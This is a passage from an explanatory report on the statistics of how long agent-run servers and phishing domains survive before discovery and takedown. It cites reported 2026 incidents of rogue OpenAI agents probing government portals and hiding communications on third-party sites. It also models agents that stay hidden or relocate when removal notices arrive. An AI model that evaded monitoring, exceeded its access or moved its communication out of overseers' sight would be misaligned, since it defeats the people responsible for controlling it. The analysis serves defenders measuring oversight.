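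A complete list wouldn't change the median either, because 1,000 of the 1,100 servers that started during the ten weeks lasted 2 days. Total running time is more informative. The 100 hidden servers have been up for 35 days on average, or 3,500 server-days in total, while the 1,000 conspicuous ones ran for about 2,000.

Phishing domains show how uneven discovery can be. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, studied 690,502 domains that appeared on blocklists, which are published lists of known phishing addresses, between July 2021 and October 2024. They found registration dates for 76% of them. The median time from registration to detection was 42.4 days, but it depended greatly on which brand the domain imitated:

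| Imitated brand | Median delay (days) | Mean delay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Ozon, a Russian online shop | 1.3 | 42.9 |
| US Postal Service | 1.4 | 59 |
| Facebook | 52.5 | 275 |
| Microsoft | 440.4 | 719 |

Lim and colleagues suggest that closer monitoring or cruder attacks might explain the quick detections. Whatever the reason, the mix of brands affects the overall median delay. Fake postal-service domains were rare in 2021 and 2022 and then became very common. A surge like that lowers the median even if the blocklists get no faster at finding any particular kind of phishing.

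Lim and colleagues also split the domains by origin. Attackers had registered about two thirds of them for phishing, and these had a median delay of 16.3 days and a mean of 206.4 days. The study treats the rest as legitimate sites that attackers had taken over, and these had a median delay of 86 days and a mean of 332.1 days. The medians are safer to use because the means are inconsistent. The study's overall mean of 286.2 days is too high if about two thirds of the domains had a mean of 206.4 days.

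The 86 days for hijacked sites are counted from when the original owner registered the domain, possibly years before the attack, so they don't measure how long the phishing went unnoticed. They therefore can't show that a hijacked site hides phishing better, even though the fake page sits among ordinary content. The figure is also surprisingly low for established sites. The study identifies attackers' domains mainly by their names, such as a misspelt brand or a random string of letters, and counts any domain that fits none of its patterns as hijacked. The hijacked group therefore probably includes many domains that attackers registered under unremarkable names, which would also be the least likely to attract attention.

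After detection, the domains stayed registered for another 11.5 days on average. Half of them had already been registered for more than six weeks when they were detected. Some of that earlier time may have been harmless, because an attacker can register a domain long before putting a phishing page on it.

These delays cover only domains that appeared on at least one blocklist by October 2024. If domains missed by every list were counted as still undetected, the median would be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

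The choice of blocklist also affects which domains are counted. The APWG list, which Lee and colleagues also used, generally listed a domain first, and four of the other lists followed with median lags of 2.3 to 4.4 days. A domain that lasted only two days after its APWG listing might therefore be missing from a study based on one of the slower lists. The longest median lag, 930.8 days for phishunt.io, is probably an artefact, because Lim and colleagues had APWG data from July 2021 but collected phishunt.io only from the end of May 2024. Any domain that APWG listed in 2021 would seem to reach phishunt.io years late.

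### Agent activity that came to light months later

There is no comparable study of discovery delays for AI agents, but incidents from 2026 show that the delay can last for months. The OpenAI agent that got into Australian health portals entered the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. On 10 September, 84 days later, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

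Researchers found still earlier activity by going through old public records. The security service urlquery.net scans web addresses that its users submit and publishes many of the results. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans from between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from AI agents, in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, led the study and published it on 23 September.

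Cable and colleagues rate their evidence as higher or moderate confidence. The higher-confidence evidence starts on 6 March 2026, about two months before any of the agent incidents already public. The November evidence consists of bursts of attempts to find theme-park figures and Thai government statistics. Those attempts were less sophisticated, and Cable and colleagues are less sure that the same agents made them. The latest activity in the study is from 16 September, a week before publication.

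A scan has no lifetime as a server does, but these dates show how much a start point can depend on which records somebody has read. Suppose one operation was behind all this activity and the incidents already known. Measured up to 16 September, it would have lasted 134 days from 5 May, when the earliest of those incidents began, 194 days from 6 March, or about 300 days from November. Cable and colleagues link only some of the scans to agents from OpenAI, so a single operation is far from certain.

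The records are also incomplete. Some scans on urlquery.net are private, and Cable and colleagues say they can't rule out successful break-ins through private scans or other channels. Even if the March evidence is right, agents may have been doing the same things earlier without leaving a public trace.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a second source can add. The researchers searched a Portuguese web archive as well as the urlquery data, and found that agents had made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on a single day, 17 June. They also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada from 28 May and 9 June, which they don't confidently attribute to OpenAI. Requests and scans are different units, but the additional archive yielded several times as many records as the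 whole earlier dataset. The researchers didn't find agents obtaining non-public information in either set of records.

The new archive doesn't remove the selection effect, because both sources cover only agents that used those services. An agent that rented a server but used neither service would be missing from both sources.

### When people start looking harder

Measured lifetimes change as search effort changes over time. The table uses the earlier example of ten servers a day, nine lasting 2 days and one lasting 60, and varies only the rate at which defenders discover them. As before, the servers keep running after they are discovered.

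| Discovery rate per day | Servers found, per ten started | Long-lived share of those found | Average lifetime of those found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 72% | 43.6 days |
| 5% | 1.8 | 53% | 32.5 days |
| 50% | 6.7 | 15% | 10.7 days |
| All found | 10 | 10% | 7.8 days |

If a new detector raises the discovery rate from 5% to 50%, the average survival time falls by two thirds, even though every server lasts as long as before. A defender who published only this average would appear to have made servers disappear three times faster.

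A new detector that is good at finding hidden assets can also raise the average takedown time. In the example with 100 conspicuous servers a week, suppose a new scanner finds half of the 100 hidden servers at the end of week ten and hosts remove them at once. Those 50 have been running for 35 days on average. Together with that week's 100 conspicuous servers, they raise the average from 2 days to 13. The average therefore worsens in the week when the defenders improved most, while the median stays at 2 days.

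Publicity can have the same effect as a new detector. Within hours of the report on the German wiki in early September 2026, a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, was sharing other sites where agents had posted, after telling his own AI agent to search for the odd names and phrases they reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on 10 September that Wiedermann-Möller's group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. A day earlier, Fortune (2026) had put the number of additional sites at 12. The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reported that six sets of investigators had each counted more than ten, and that one had counted 18.

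The agents had used those 18 sites between May and July. A chart of affected sites by date of discovery would show a spike in September, but only because more people were looking then. Plotting the sites by the date of the first agent post would put the activity in the right months, though the most recent months would always show too few sites until searchers found the rest.

The extra finds also differ from the original one. Axios notes that most consisted of a handful of posts and that many lacked independent confirmation. Sites with so few posts usually have a short gap between the first and the last, so adding them probably lowers the average duration of known agent activity. Searching for familiar names and phrases also tends to turn up more of the same operation, and adding volunteers would not make agents that used different wording any easier to find.

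The known total has grown as people have kept searching. An independent researcher counted more than 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal between 13 April and 19 June. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* reports his view that OpenAI agents were "highly likely" to be responsible, but nobody has confirmed this. By 14 October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* listed three more cases that volunteers had found, two of which had no known model or operator.

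OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' internet use during training and evaluation. Its chief executive described the review as "extensive and ongoing", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). A developer can check internal logs that outsiders can't see, so the review may find different kinds of cases from those in public archives, including some that left no public trace. For that reason, any jump in the figures after OpenAI publishes its results will be hard to interpret.

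Records from a decoy begin only when the decoy is set up. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attacks, that looked like exposed AI infrastructure. One visitor was an agent that human operators had built to hijack other AI systems. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of network addresses, but TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec gives no number of operators or victims.

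The honeypot has no records from before it was set up, so an operation that had already been running for a year would look new. The honeypot also attracts only agents that look for targets, so it would never record a hidden cluster that only runs a model.

Defenders can guard against some of these false trends by recording which detector found each asset. They can then recalculate this year's figures using only the detectors that were already running last year. In the hidden-server example, leaving out the new scanner's 50 finds brings the average back to 2 days, which shows that takedowns of conspicuous servers haven't slowed. The comparison is fair only if the old detectors still work as well as they did, and agents may have learned to avoid them. This method also can't count the hidden servers that every detector missed. Defenders can only estimate their number by making further assumptions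 about how discovery works.

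## Correcting for late discovery and estimating what was missed

If defenders know how old each asset was when they found it, they can correct lifetime estimates for late discovery without knowing how many assets they missed. They count each asset as at risk of removal only from its age at discovery, a method statisticians call *delayed entry*. A server they find on its fourth day could not have appeared in their records as removed on day two, so it shouldn't count as having survived day two.

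Suppose defenders find six agent-run servers and follow each one until it ends. Their ages in days at discovery and at the end are (0, 2), (0, 5), (1, 8), (4, 12), (6, 15) and (7, 20). An ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve treats all six as at risk from day 0 and gives a median lifetime of 8 days. But the last three servers are in the data only because they lasted at least 4, 6 and 7 days. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial on medical registers, calls this error immortality bias, because the calculation includes time in which no recorded case could have ended.

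The corrected estimate is still a product of terms 1 − d/n, but n is now the number of assets discovered before age t whose end age is t or later.

| Day | At risk (n) | Ended (d) | 1 − d/n | Corrected S(t) | S(t) ignoring entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
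| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On day 2 only the first three servers are at risk, so a single ending lowers the curve by a third instead of a sixth. The risk set grows between day 5 and day 8 because two servers join and only one leaves. The corrected median is 5 days. The method treats censored servers as Kaplan-Meier does.

The astronomer Donald Lynden-Bell published this estimator in 1971 to study quasars, which are very bright, distant objects. MIT's *Truncation, the Lynden-Bell estimator, and galaxy data* (2012) explains that a survey records an object only if it is bright enough to be visible at its distance. Similarly, defenders record a server only if it lasts until they find it. *The central limit theorem under random truncation* (2008) describes the estimator as the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the curve that makes the data most probable, with no shape assumed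 in advance.

Adding discovery age to a regression as an explanatory variable is not a substitute for delayed entry. In *Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts*, the cancer survivors joined the study a median of eight years after diagnosis. The paper notes that such a variable leaves the selection uncorrected, and it uses delayed entry when measuring time from diagnosis.

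### When very few assets are at risk early on

Defenders seldom find an asset on its first day, so the earliest risk sets are often tiny. If they had found the second and third servers on day 3 instead of days 0 and 1, only one server would be at risk on day 2. That server ends that day, so the first term in the product is 1 − 1/1 = 0. The curve then stays at zero, even though the other five servers ran for 5 to 20 days.

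Less extreme versions occur in real data. Wu and Chappell (2026), in *Estimating Baseline Survival Function in the Proportional Hazards Model Under Monotone Hazards*, studied 96 men in a Californian retirement home, whose records begin when they moved in. At each of the first two drops in the survival curve, at about age 65, only two men were under observation. If one of the two died each time, two deaths out of 96 men cut the estimated survival to a quarter. In simulated data with a few very early entrants, true survival at the tested age was 50%, but the delayed-entry estimate averaged about 20%. A method that ignored delayed entry averaged 74%.

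Wu and Chappell reduce the problem by assuming that the hazard never falls with age, which brought the average estimate to 39%. That assumption is reasonable for elderly people but probably wrong for agent-run servers. Hosts remove the conspicuous servers first, so those that survive longer are increasingly the well-hidden ones, and the hazard falls with age.

A safer remedy is to start the curve later. *Piecewise Constant Hazard Estimation with the Fused Lasso* (2024) recommends a starting age somewhat above zero whenever the data have delayed entry. The curve then describes only assets that reach that age. *Anytime-valid inference for conditional hazard and survival functions with streaming data* (2026) explains that the data contain no information about survival below the earliest entry age. In the example where the curve collapsed, starting at day 3 gives survival estimates of 2/3 on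 day 5 and 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 on day 8. Servers that reach day 3 therefore have a median lifetime of 8 days, and the defenders should report separately that they can't estimate how many end before day 3.

### What the correction assumes

The correction requires known start dates, a discovery age unrelated to lifetime, and some chance of discovery for every asset. All three are doubtful for agent-run assets, though not equally.

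Start dates are mainly a problem for outsiders. If a researcher uses the discovery date as the start date, every asset has a discovery age of zero and the correction for late discovery has no effect. The six servers would then have a median lifetime of 7 days.

The assumption about discovery age is less plausible, because discovery usually leads to takedown. For example, suppose undiscovered servers shut down at a rate of 1% a day, defenders discover them at a rate of 5% a day, and discovered servers end at a rate of 20% a day. The average lifetime is then about 21 days, of which nearly 17 pass before discovery or shutdown. The delayed-entry method uses only the time after discovery, when the rate is always 20%, so it gives an average of 5 days. Averaging the full lifetimes of the discovered servers gives 22 days, which is much closer. When defenders cause most of the endings themselves,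 the corrected curve therefore estimates how long servers last after discovery, and defenders need other evidence for the time before it.

Discovery age and lifetime can also have a common cause. Well-hidden servers, for example, tend to be found late and last long. In simulations, *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* showed that the usual correction became more biased as such common causes grew stronger, but weighting the cases to match an untruncated comparison group kept the bias low. A cloud provider that records every account from its opening might supply such a group. However, the weights can only balance recorded characteristics, and how well an agent hides may not be recorded.

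A test that Wei-Yann Tsai published in 1990 can sometimes detect a link between discovery age and lifetime. It compares pairs of cases that were under observation at the same age and checks whether the one that entered later also lasted longer. The six servers form nine such pairs with different discovery ages, and the server found later lasted longer in all nine. If discovery age were unrelated to lifetime, a pattern this consistent would occur less than 1% of the time. The corrected median of 5 days is therefore probably too low, because the early part of the curve is estimated from servers that seem to have been shorter-lived than the rest.

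### Using the ages at discovery

Delayed entry takes the ages at discovery as given, so it doesn't use them to estimate lifetimes. Those ages also contain information about lifetimes if servers start at a steady rate and defenders count every running server on a single day.

Because of length bias, a server's chance of being in the data is proportional to its lifetime t. If f(t) is the density of lifetimes among all servers and μ is their mean, the density among the counted ones is t f(t)/μ. A server with lifetime t is equally likely to have any age between 0 and t on that day, which contributes a factor of 1/t. The joint density of current age and eventual lifetime is therefore f(t)/μ. For a server that is still running at age c when follow-up ends, it becomes S(c)/μ. The length-biased likelihood of the data is

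L = ∏ f(t) / μ × ∏ S(c) / μ

where the first product covers the servers that ended and the second covers those still running. The delayed-entry likelihood has S(a), the probability of surviving to the discovery age a, in place of μ.

When every lifetime is complete, maximising L amounts to giving each server a weight of 1/t. In the earlier snapshot of 18 two-day servers and 60 sixty-day ones, the weights add up to 18/2 + 60/60 = 10. The weighted average is 78/10 = 7.8 days, which is the true mean, while the unweighted average is 46.6 days.

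Length bias has misled medical researchers about how long people live with dementia. *A Reevaluation of the Duration of Survival After the Onset of Dementia* (Wolfson, Wolfson and colleagues, 2001) used a Canadian survey that had screened 10,263 people aged 65 or over, and followed 821 of those who already had dementia for about five years. Anyone whose illness had progressed quickly was likely to have died before the survey. Correcting for this lowered the estimate of median survival after the onset of symptoms from 6.6 years (95% interval 6.2 to 7.1) to 3.3 years (2.7 to 4.0).

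Wolfson and colleagues made the correction with Mei-Cheng Wang's 1991 method, a form of delayed entry that doesn't require a steady rate of new cases. In 2002, three of them, Masoud Asgharian, Cyr Emile M'Lan and David Wolfson, published an analysis based on the full length-biased likelihood.

A study in England and Wales provides an independent check because it followed 13,004 older people and recorded the 438 who developed dementia. Their median survival was 4.5 years, according to NEJM Clinician. This is closer to the corrected Canadian figure than to the uncorrected one. The remaining difference may be due to age, since corrected median survival in the Canadian data ranged from 5.7 years for people whose symptoms began between 65 and 74 to 2.8 years for those aged 85 or over.

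The onset dates in the Canadian study were imperfect. They came from interview questions, such as when the person first saw a doctor about memory problems, and were missing for 185 of the 1,132 people with dementia. Those 185 people were excluded, and they had milder dementia on average. Start dates for agent-run servers are also unlikely to be missing at random, since an agent that hides well may leave fewer traces of when it began.

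Assuming a steady start rate can make estimates more precise. In two medical datasets, *Smoothing methods to estimate the hazard rate under double truncation* (2021) got much narrower confidence intervals by assuming a form for the truncation times than by leaving them unspecified. But assuming a steady rate is risky when a technology is spreading quickly. If the number of new servers in the snapshot example doubled every two weeks, more of the servers running on any day would be young and short-lived. Weighting by 1/t would then overcorrect and give an average of 4.1 days instead of 7.8.

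### Weighting by the chance of discovery

A more general correction weights each discovered asset by 1/p, where p is its probability of discovery. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson described this approach in 1952 for sample surveys. When defenders discover servers at 5% a day, as in an earlier example, they find 9.5% of the 2-day servers and 95% of the 60-day ones. If there are 900 short-lived servers and 100 long-lived ones, they find about 86 and 95 respectively. Each discovered short-lived server counts as about 10.5 servers and each long-lived one as 1.05, so the weighted totals are 900 and 100 and the average is again 7.8 days.

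Large weights make the result sensitive to errors in p. If the defenders believed they had found 15% of the short-lived servers instead of 9.5%, they would estimate that there were 571 such servers, and their estimate of the average lifetime would rise to 10.6 days.

If hosts remove servers on discovery, nobody learns how long the servers would have lasted, and defenders can't calculate the discovery probability p from the lifetime. Defenders can instead group assets by features that exist from the start, such as the hosting company, and estimate p for each group. This corrects for differences between groups but not for any link between discovery and lifetime within a group.

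The most direct way to measure p is to plant harmless test servers that imitate agent-run ones, keep them secret from the analysts, and count how many the analysts find. The defenders can run some test servers for 2 days and others for 60 to see how much the discovery probability differs. There appears to be no published study of this kind for agent-run infrastructure.

A precise estimate would require many test servers. If analysts find 10 of 40 test servers in a month, the estimated probability of detecting a server in that time is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%. If they also find 30 real servers that month, the estimated total is 120, but it could plausibly be between 75 and 210. Test servers also represent only the real servers they resemble, and a defender can't easily imitate a hiding method that no defender has seen.

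Where a complete register exists, defenders can measure coverage by drawing a random sample from it. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), which measured how many websites opt out of AI training, relied on lists of domains from the public web archive Common Crawl. To check one list, the researchers drew 10,000 domains at random from all 493,505 registered under Slovakia's .sk ending. The list included 2,254 of them, so it covered about 23% of .sk domains. The researchers couldn't repeat the check for the other four countries in the study, whose registries don't publish their lists of registered domains.

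A cloud provider could do something similar by inspecting a random sample of its own accounts and checking which of the agent-run accounts its detectors had already flagged. This would work for ordinary agents, but if only one account in 10,000 belongs to a rogue agent, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one, too few to estimate a discovery probability.

Records of an attacker's own activity can serve as another check. *1000 days of UDP*, a presentation on decoy servers that record denial-of-service attacks, charts which attacks from the attack-for-hire service vDOS the decoys recorded and which they missed. Coverage varied with the number of decoys running and was much lower on some days. A discovery probability measured in one month may therefore be wrong for the next.

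### Capture-recapture

Two independent lists can give an estimate of the total without a register or test servers. Say that one threat feed (a regularly updated list of malicious assets) contains 60 agent-run servers, another contains 50, and 20 are on both. Together the feeds have found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 servers. The second feed found 20 of the 60 on the first, or one third. If it also found one third of all servers, its 50 imply a total of 150:

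N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

That leaves 60 that neither feed caught. This calculation is called *capture-recapture* because biologists use it for animals that they catch, mark, release and catch again. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces it to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. The estimate is imprecise with numbers this small, and a rough 95% interval for the total is 110 to 190.

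The total alone doesn't correct a lifetime estimate, but applying the formula separately to short-lived and long-lived servers can. Suppose the counts split as follows:

| | First feed | Second feed | On both | Found in all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 30 | 20 | 4 | 46 | 150 |
| Long-lived | 30 | 30 | 16 | 44 | 56 |

Long-lived servers are 49% of those found but only 27% of the estimated total. That total is 206, compared with 150 from the combined calculation, which wrongly treated all servers as equally easy to find. Long-lived servers make up most of the overlap between the feeds, which made the feeds look more complete than they were.

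Shared sources cause a similar error. If the feeds copy from each other or buy from the same supplier, a server on one feed is more likely to be on the other. If the true total is 150 and sharing raises the overlap from 20 to 40, the estimate falls to 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. The defenders would know of 70 servers and believe they had missed 5, when they had missed 80.

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* describes how Lawrence and Giles estimated the number of indexable web pages in 1998 from the overlap between six search engines. They recognised that their estimate was a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. In 2004, Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data, allowing some pages to be easier to find than others, and got about two and a half times the original figure.

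Other errors make the estimate too high. If five of the servers on both feeds are listed under different addresses and investigators don't match them, the recorded overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 200. The estimate is also too high when feeds specialise in different threats, because they overlap less. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared users' domain lookups with several free blocklists and found no matches in common between a phishing list and a malware list. With an overlap of zero, the formula has no finite answer. The overlap is most likely zero because the lists collect different kinds of domain, not because there are an enormous number of malicious domains.

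*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied capture-recapture to two major phishing reports over 80 days. To limit the matching problem, it grouped similar phishing attempts into scams and also counted blocks of 256 neighbouring network addresses. It estimated that the reports had captured about 40% of the scams but 80% of the address blocks. Much of that difference is expected because a single reported page is enough to put a whole block on the list. Estimates of coverage for agent-run infrastructure would also depend heavily on whether defenders counted operations, servers or hosting companies.

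Cambridge researchers used the method on attacks that flood a victim with replies from misconfigured servers. Light Blue Touchpaper's *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks* reports that they ran honeypots posing as such servers and estimated from the overlap between them that they could see between 85.1% and 96.6% of attacks. But when other researchers compared a commercial honeypot network with traffic at a large internet exchange, the honeypots had recorded only about 8% of the attacks seen there. The figures aren't directly comparable because the networks and the definitions of an attack differ. However, overlap between honeypots can't reveal attackers who avoid all of them, so estimated coverage could be high even if such attackers were common.

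### Assets that nobody can find

If defenders plant 40 well-hidden test clusters and find none, the discovery probability could still be as high as 7%, in which case each real cluster they find stands for about 14. The probability could also be zero, and then weighting can't correct for the missed clusters because there are no discovered clusters to weight.

The other methods have the same limit. Adding a hundred or a million undiscoverable servers to any example in this section wouldn't change the defenders' data, so the data can't show how many such servers exist. Astronomers face this problem with faint galaxies. MIT's notes say that the total number of galaxies, even in one direction of the sky, can't reasonably be estimated from a sample limited by brightness.

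Defenders can still calculate how much undiscoverable assets could change a result. Let q be their share of all assets, and let S_d(t) be the survival function of the discoverable ones. At any age, the undiscoverable assets might all have ended or might all still be running, so overall survival lies between two limits:

(1 − q) S_d(t) ≤ S(t) ≤ (1 − q) S_d(t) + q

If undiscoverable assets last at least as long as the others, which seems likely when nobody can remove them, the lower limit rises to S_d(t). Taking the corrected curve for the six servers as S_d, and ignoring sampling error, the limits on the median lifetime are:

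| Undiscoverable share | Median with no further assumption | Median if undiscoverable assets last at least as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 days | 5 days |
| 20% | 5 to 8 days | 5 to 8 days |
| 40% | 2 to 15 days | 5 to 15 days |
| 60% | No limits | 5 days or more |

A wide range reflects the uncertainty here, but the data can't determine q, so choosing it is a matter of judgement. It is often more useful to calculate how large q would have to be to overturn a conclusion, which is a form of *sensitivity analysis*. For example, the claim that at least half of all servers are gone by day 8 holds as long as no more than 25% are undiscoverable, even if none of the undiscoverable servers ever end.

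The same calculation works for trends. If estimated survival to 30 days fell from 40% one year to 20% the next, while the undiscoverable share of servers rose from zero to 25% and those servers all kept running, overall survival in the second year would be 0.75 × 20% + 25%, or 40%. Takedowns would not have improved at all. A defender who publishes the fall should also publish the 25% undiscoverable share that would cancel it, so that readers can judge whether agents could have become that much better at hiding in a year.

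## Takedown, abandonment and relocation as different endings

Most survival curves so far treat every ending as a takedown. An outside observer usually sees only that a server has stopped responding, and only some of the possible reasons are evidence that defences work.

| What happened | Does it measure defence? | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| A host or registrar removed the asset | Yes | Suspension record, abuse ticket, hold code on a domain |
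| The developer stopped the agent | Only if somebody had noticed a problem | Developer's logs or public statement |
| The agent finished its task | No | Finished output, scheduled end of the job |
| A payment lapsed | Not usually | Billing records, a domain's expiry date |
| The agent or its operator abandoned the asset | No | An account that is open and paid for but idle |
| The operation moved elsewhere | Only if it moved to avoid removal | The same activity on a new asset, a large data transfer just before |
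| The asset is still running out of sight | No, because nothing has ended | Probes from another network or at the last known address |

Assets that keep running out of sight should count as censored, and they can be common. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, studied ordinary newly registered domains, rather than known malicious ones, after they had disappeared from the domain name system. The researchers contacted the servers behind these domains every day to check whether the servers still presented the domain's security certificate. Of about 675,000 certificates, 32% were still in use at least 60 days after the domain disappeared. Anyone watching only the domain names would have recorded those servers as gone. The true share may be higher because the researchers checked only each server's last known address.

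### The rate of takedown and the share taken down

Statisticians call two kinds of ending *competing risks* when one prevents the other. For example, *Evaluating mortality in intensive care units* treats leaving the unit alive as a competing risk for dying there. Similarly, if an agent abandons a server on day 10, the host can't end its activity there on day 20.

Two quantities describe takedowns in this situation. The *cause-specific hazard* is the rate at which assets still running at age t end through cause k:

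h_k(t) = the limit, as Δ shrinks to zero, of P(t ≤ T < t + Δ, cause k | T ≥ t) / Δ

Adding up these hazards over all causes gives the overall hazard h(t). The *cumulative incidence* is the share of all assets that have ended through cause k by age t:

F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h_k(u) du

S(u) appears because cause k can end an asset at age u only if nothing else has ended it first.

Suppose defenders follow 100 agent-run servers for 30 days. Hosts take down 40, agents abandon 40, and 20 are still running. The cumulative incidence of takedown at 30 days is 40%.

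A defender who uses Kaplan-Meier and treats abandoned servers as censored gets a higher figure. If takedown and abandonment have the same constant hazard λ, then S(30) = e^(−60λ) = 0.2, so λ is about 2.7% a day. Kaplan-Meier with abandonment censored estimates the takedown probability as 1 − e^(−30λ) = 1 − √0.2, or 55%. The same calculation for abandonment gives 55%, but the two figures can't both be shares of the same 100 servers because they total 110%. *Analyses of cancer incidence and other morbidities in neutron irradiated B6CF1 mice* gives the general rule that Kaplan-Meier overestimates the probability of one kind of ending when others compete with it.

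Simple counting works here because the defenders know what happened to every server. If some cases are censored, the standard method is the estimator that Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published in 1978. At each age, it multiplies the share of assets still running just beforehand by the fraction of the risk set that ended through the cause in question, then adds these products across ages.

In the Kaplan-Meier example, hosts removed five of the ten servers, and the defender lost sight of one on day 3 and another on day 5. Suppose the defender now learns that the agent abandoned the second of those two servers on day 5, but still doesn't know what happened to the first.

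| Day | At risk | Ended | Running just before | Taken down so far | Abandoned so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 takedown | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 takedowns | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 takedown | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 abandonment | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 takedown | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

By day 10, an estimated 53% of servers have been taken down, 12% have been abandoned, and 35% are still running. Treating the abandoned server as censored would have raised the takedown estimate to 56%.

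### Which figure answers which question

The cause-specific hazard measures how fast defenders take down servers that are still running, while the cumulative incidence measures the share they eventually take down. That share also depends on how many servers end in other ways first. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling for estimation of the risk* points out that it can rise simply because a competing hazard has fallen.

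Faster abandonment can make takedowns look both rarer and quicker, even when hosts act no faster than before. In the 100-server example, suppose hosts keep removing servers at 2.7% a day but agents start abandoning them at twice the old rate. The share taken down within 30 days falls from 40% to 30%. If the defenders follow every server to its end, the average takedown time also falls, from 18.6 days to 12.4, because agents abandon many of the servers that hosts would have removed late.

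Researchers usually compare groups, such as two hosting companies, with a regression model. Cause-specific regression compares takedown hazards. The alternative, which Jason Fine and Robert Gray published in 1999, compares cumulative incidence through the *subdistribution hazard*. This is the rate of takedown among assets that hosts have not taken down, including those that have already ended in some other way.

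On day 30 of the original example, 20 servers are running and hosts are removing them at 2.7% a day, or about 0.54 servers a day. The Fine-Gray risk set also contains the 40 abandoned servers, so the subdistribution hazard is 0.54/60, or 0.9% a day, down from 2.7% on the first day. Someone who mistook this for the rate at which hosts remove running servers would think hosts had slowed down by two thirds.

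According to *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials*, Fine and Gray themselves called this risk set unnatural, but it is useful because it links the regression directly to the share taken down. *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022) recommends Fine-Gray for reporting the probability of a particular ending by a given date, and cause-specific regression for studying the process that produces the endings. A defender asking whether hosts have become faster at takedowns should therefore use the cause-specific model.

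Both models usually give a single ratio for a comparison, which assumes that the ratio stays constant over time. *Multilevel competing risks in the evaluation of nosocomial infections* explains that if the ratio for one kind of ending is constant in both models, the two ratios must be equal. When agents double their rate of abandonment, the cause-specific ratio for takedown stays at 1, but the Fine-Gray ratio starts at 1 and falls to about 0.4 by day 30, so a single number would describe it badly.

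### Agents that leave because removal is near

The 55% from Kaplan-Meier can be read as the share of servers that hosts would have taken down within 30 days without any abandonment only if the abandoned servers would otherwise have faced the same takedown hazard as the rest. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* accepts censoring at a competing event as a way to estimate the hazard, but warns that the result has no such hypothetical interpretation.

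The assumption is especially doubtful if agents can tell that removal is coming. Suppose hosts send removal notices to 50 of 100 servers on day 10. By day 11, agents have moved off 40 of those 50. Hosts remove the other 10 on day 12. The 50 servers without a notice keep running past day 30. If the defender treats relocation as censoring, 60 servers are at risk on day 12 and the estimated takedown probability is 10/60, or 17%. If no agent had moved, hosts would have taken down all 50 servers that got notices, or 50% of the total.

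This is *dependent censoring*. The agents leave the data when their takedown hazard is highest, so estimates based on the remaining servers understate how effective hosts are. The estimates can also overstate hosts' effectiveness, as they can when servers are lost from sight.

In 1975, the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that no one can detect this dependence from the data alone. Each server has two potential end times, one at which the host would remove it if the agent stayed and one at which the agent would leave if the host did nothing. The records show only which came first, and when. Tsiatis showed that a model in which the two times are independent can produce exactly the same records, however the times are actually related.

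A defender who doesn't know about the notices sees 40 departures on day 11, 10 removals on day 12 and 50 servers still running. The records would look the same if the 40 agents had left for unrelated reasons and hosts removed one in six of all the servers that reached day 12. In that case, hosts would have removed about 17 of the 100 servers if no agent had moved, compared with 50 if the notices explain the departures. The defender couldn't tell which explanation is right even with records from a thousand times as many servers.

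The cause-specific hazard and the cumulative incidence avoid this problem. Both describe what happened while the agents were free to leave, and *Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data* calls them the basic quantities that such data can identify. Defenders who want to know what would have happened if the agents couldn't leave need more assumptions or more records.

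One option is a sensitivity analysis. In the 100-server example, the defenders can assume that each abandoned server would have faced some multiple of the takedown hazard of the servers that stayed:

| Takedown hazard of abandoned servers, relative to the rest | Share that hosts would have taken down by day 30 |
|---|---|
| Zero | 40% |
| Half | 49% |
| Equal | 55% |
| Double | 64% |
| Four times | 72% |
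| Immediate removal | 80% |

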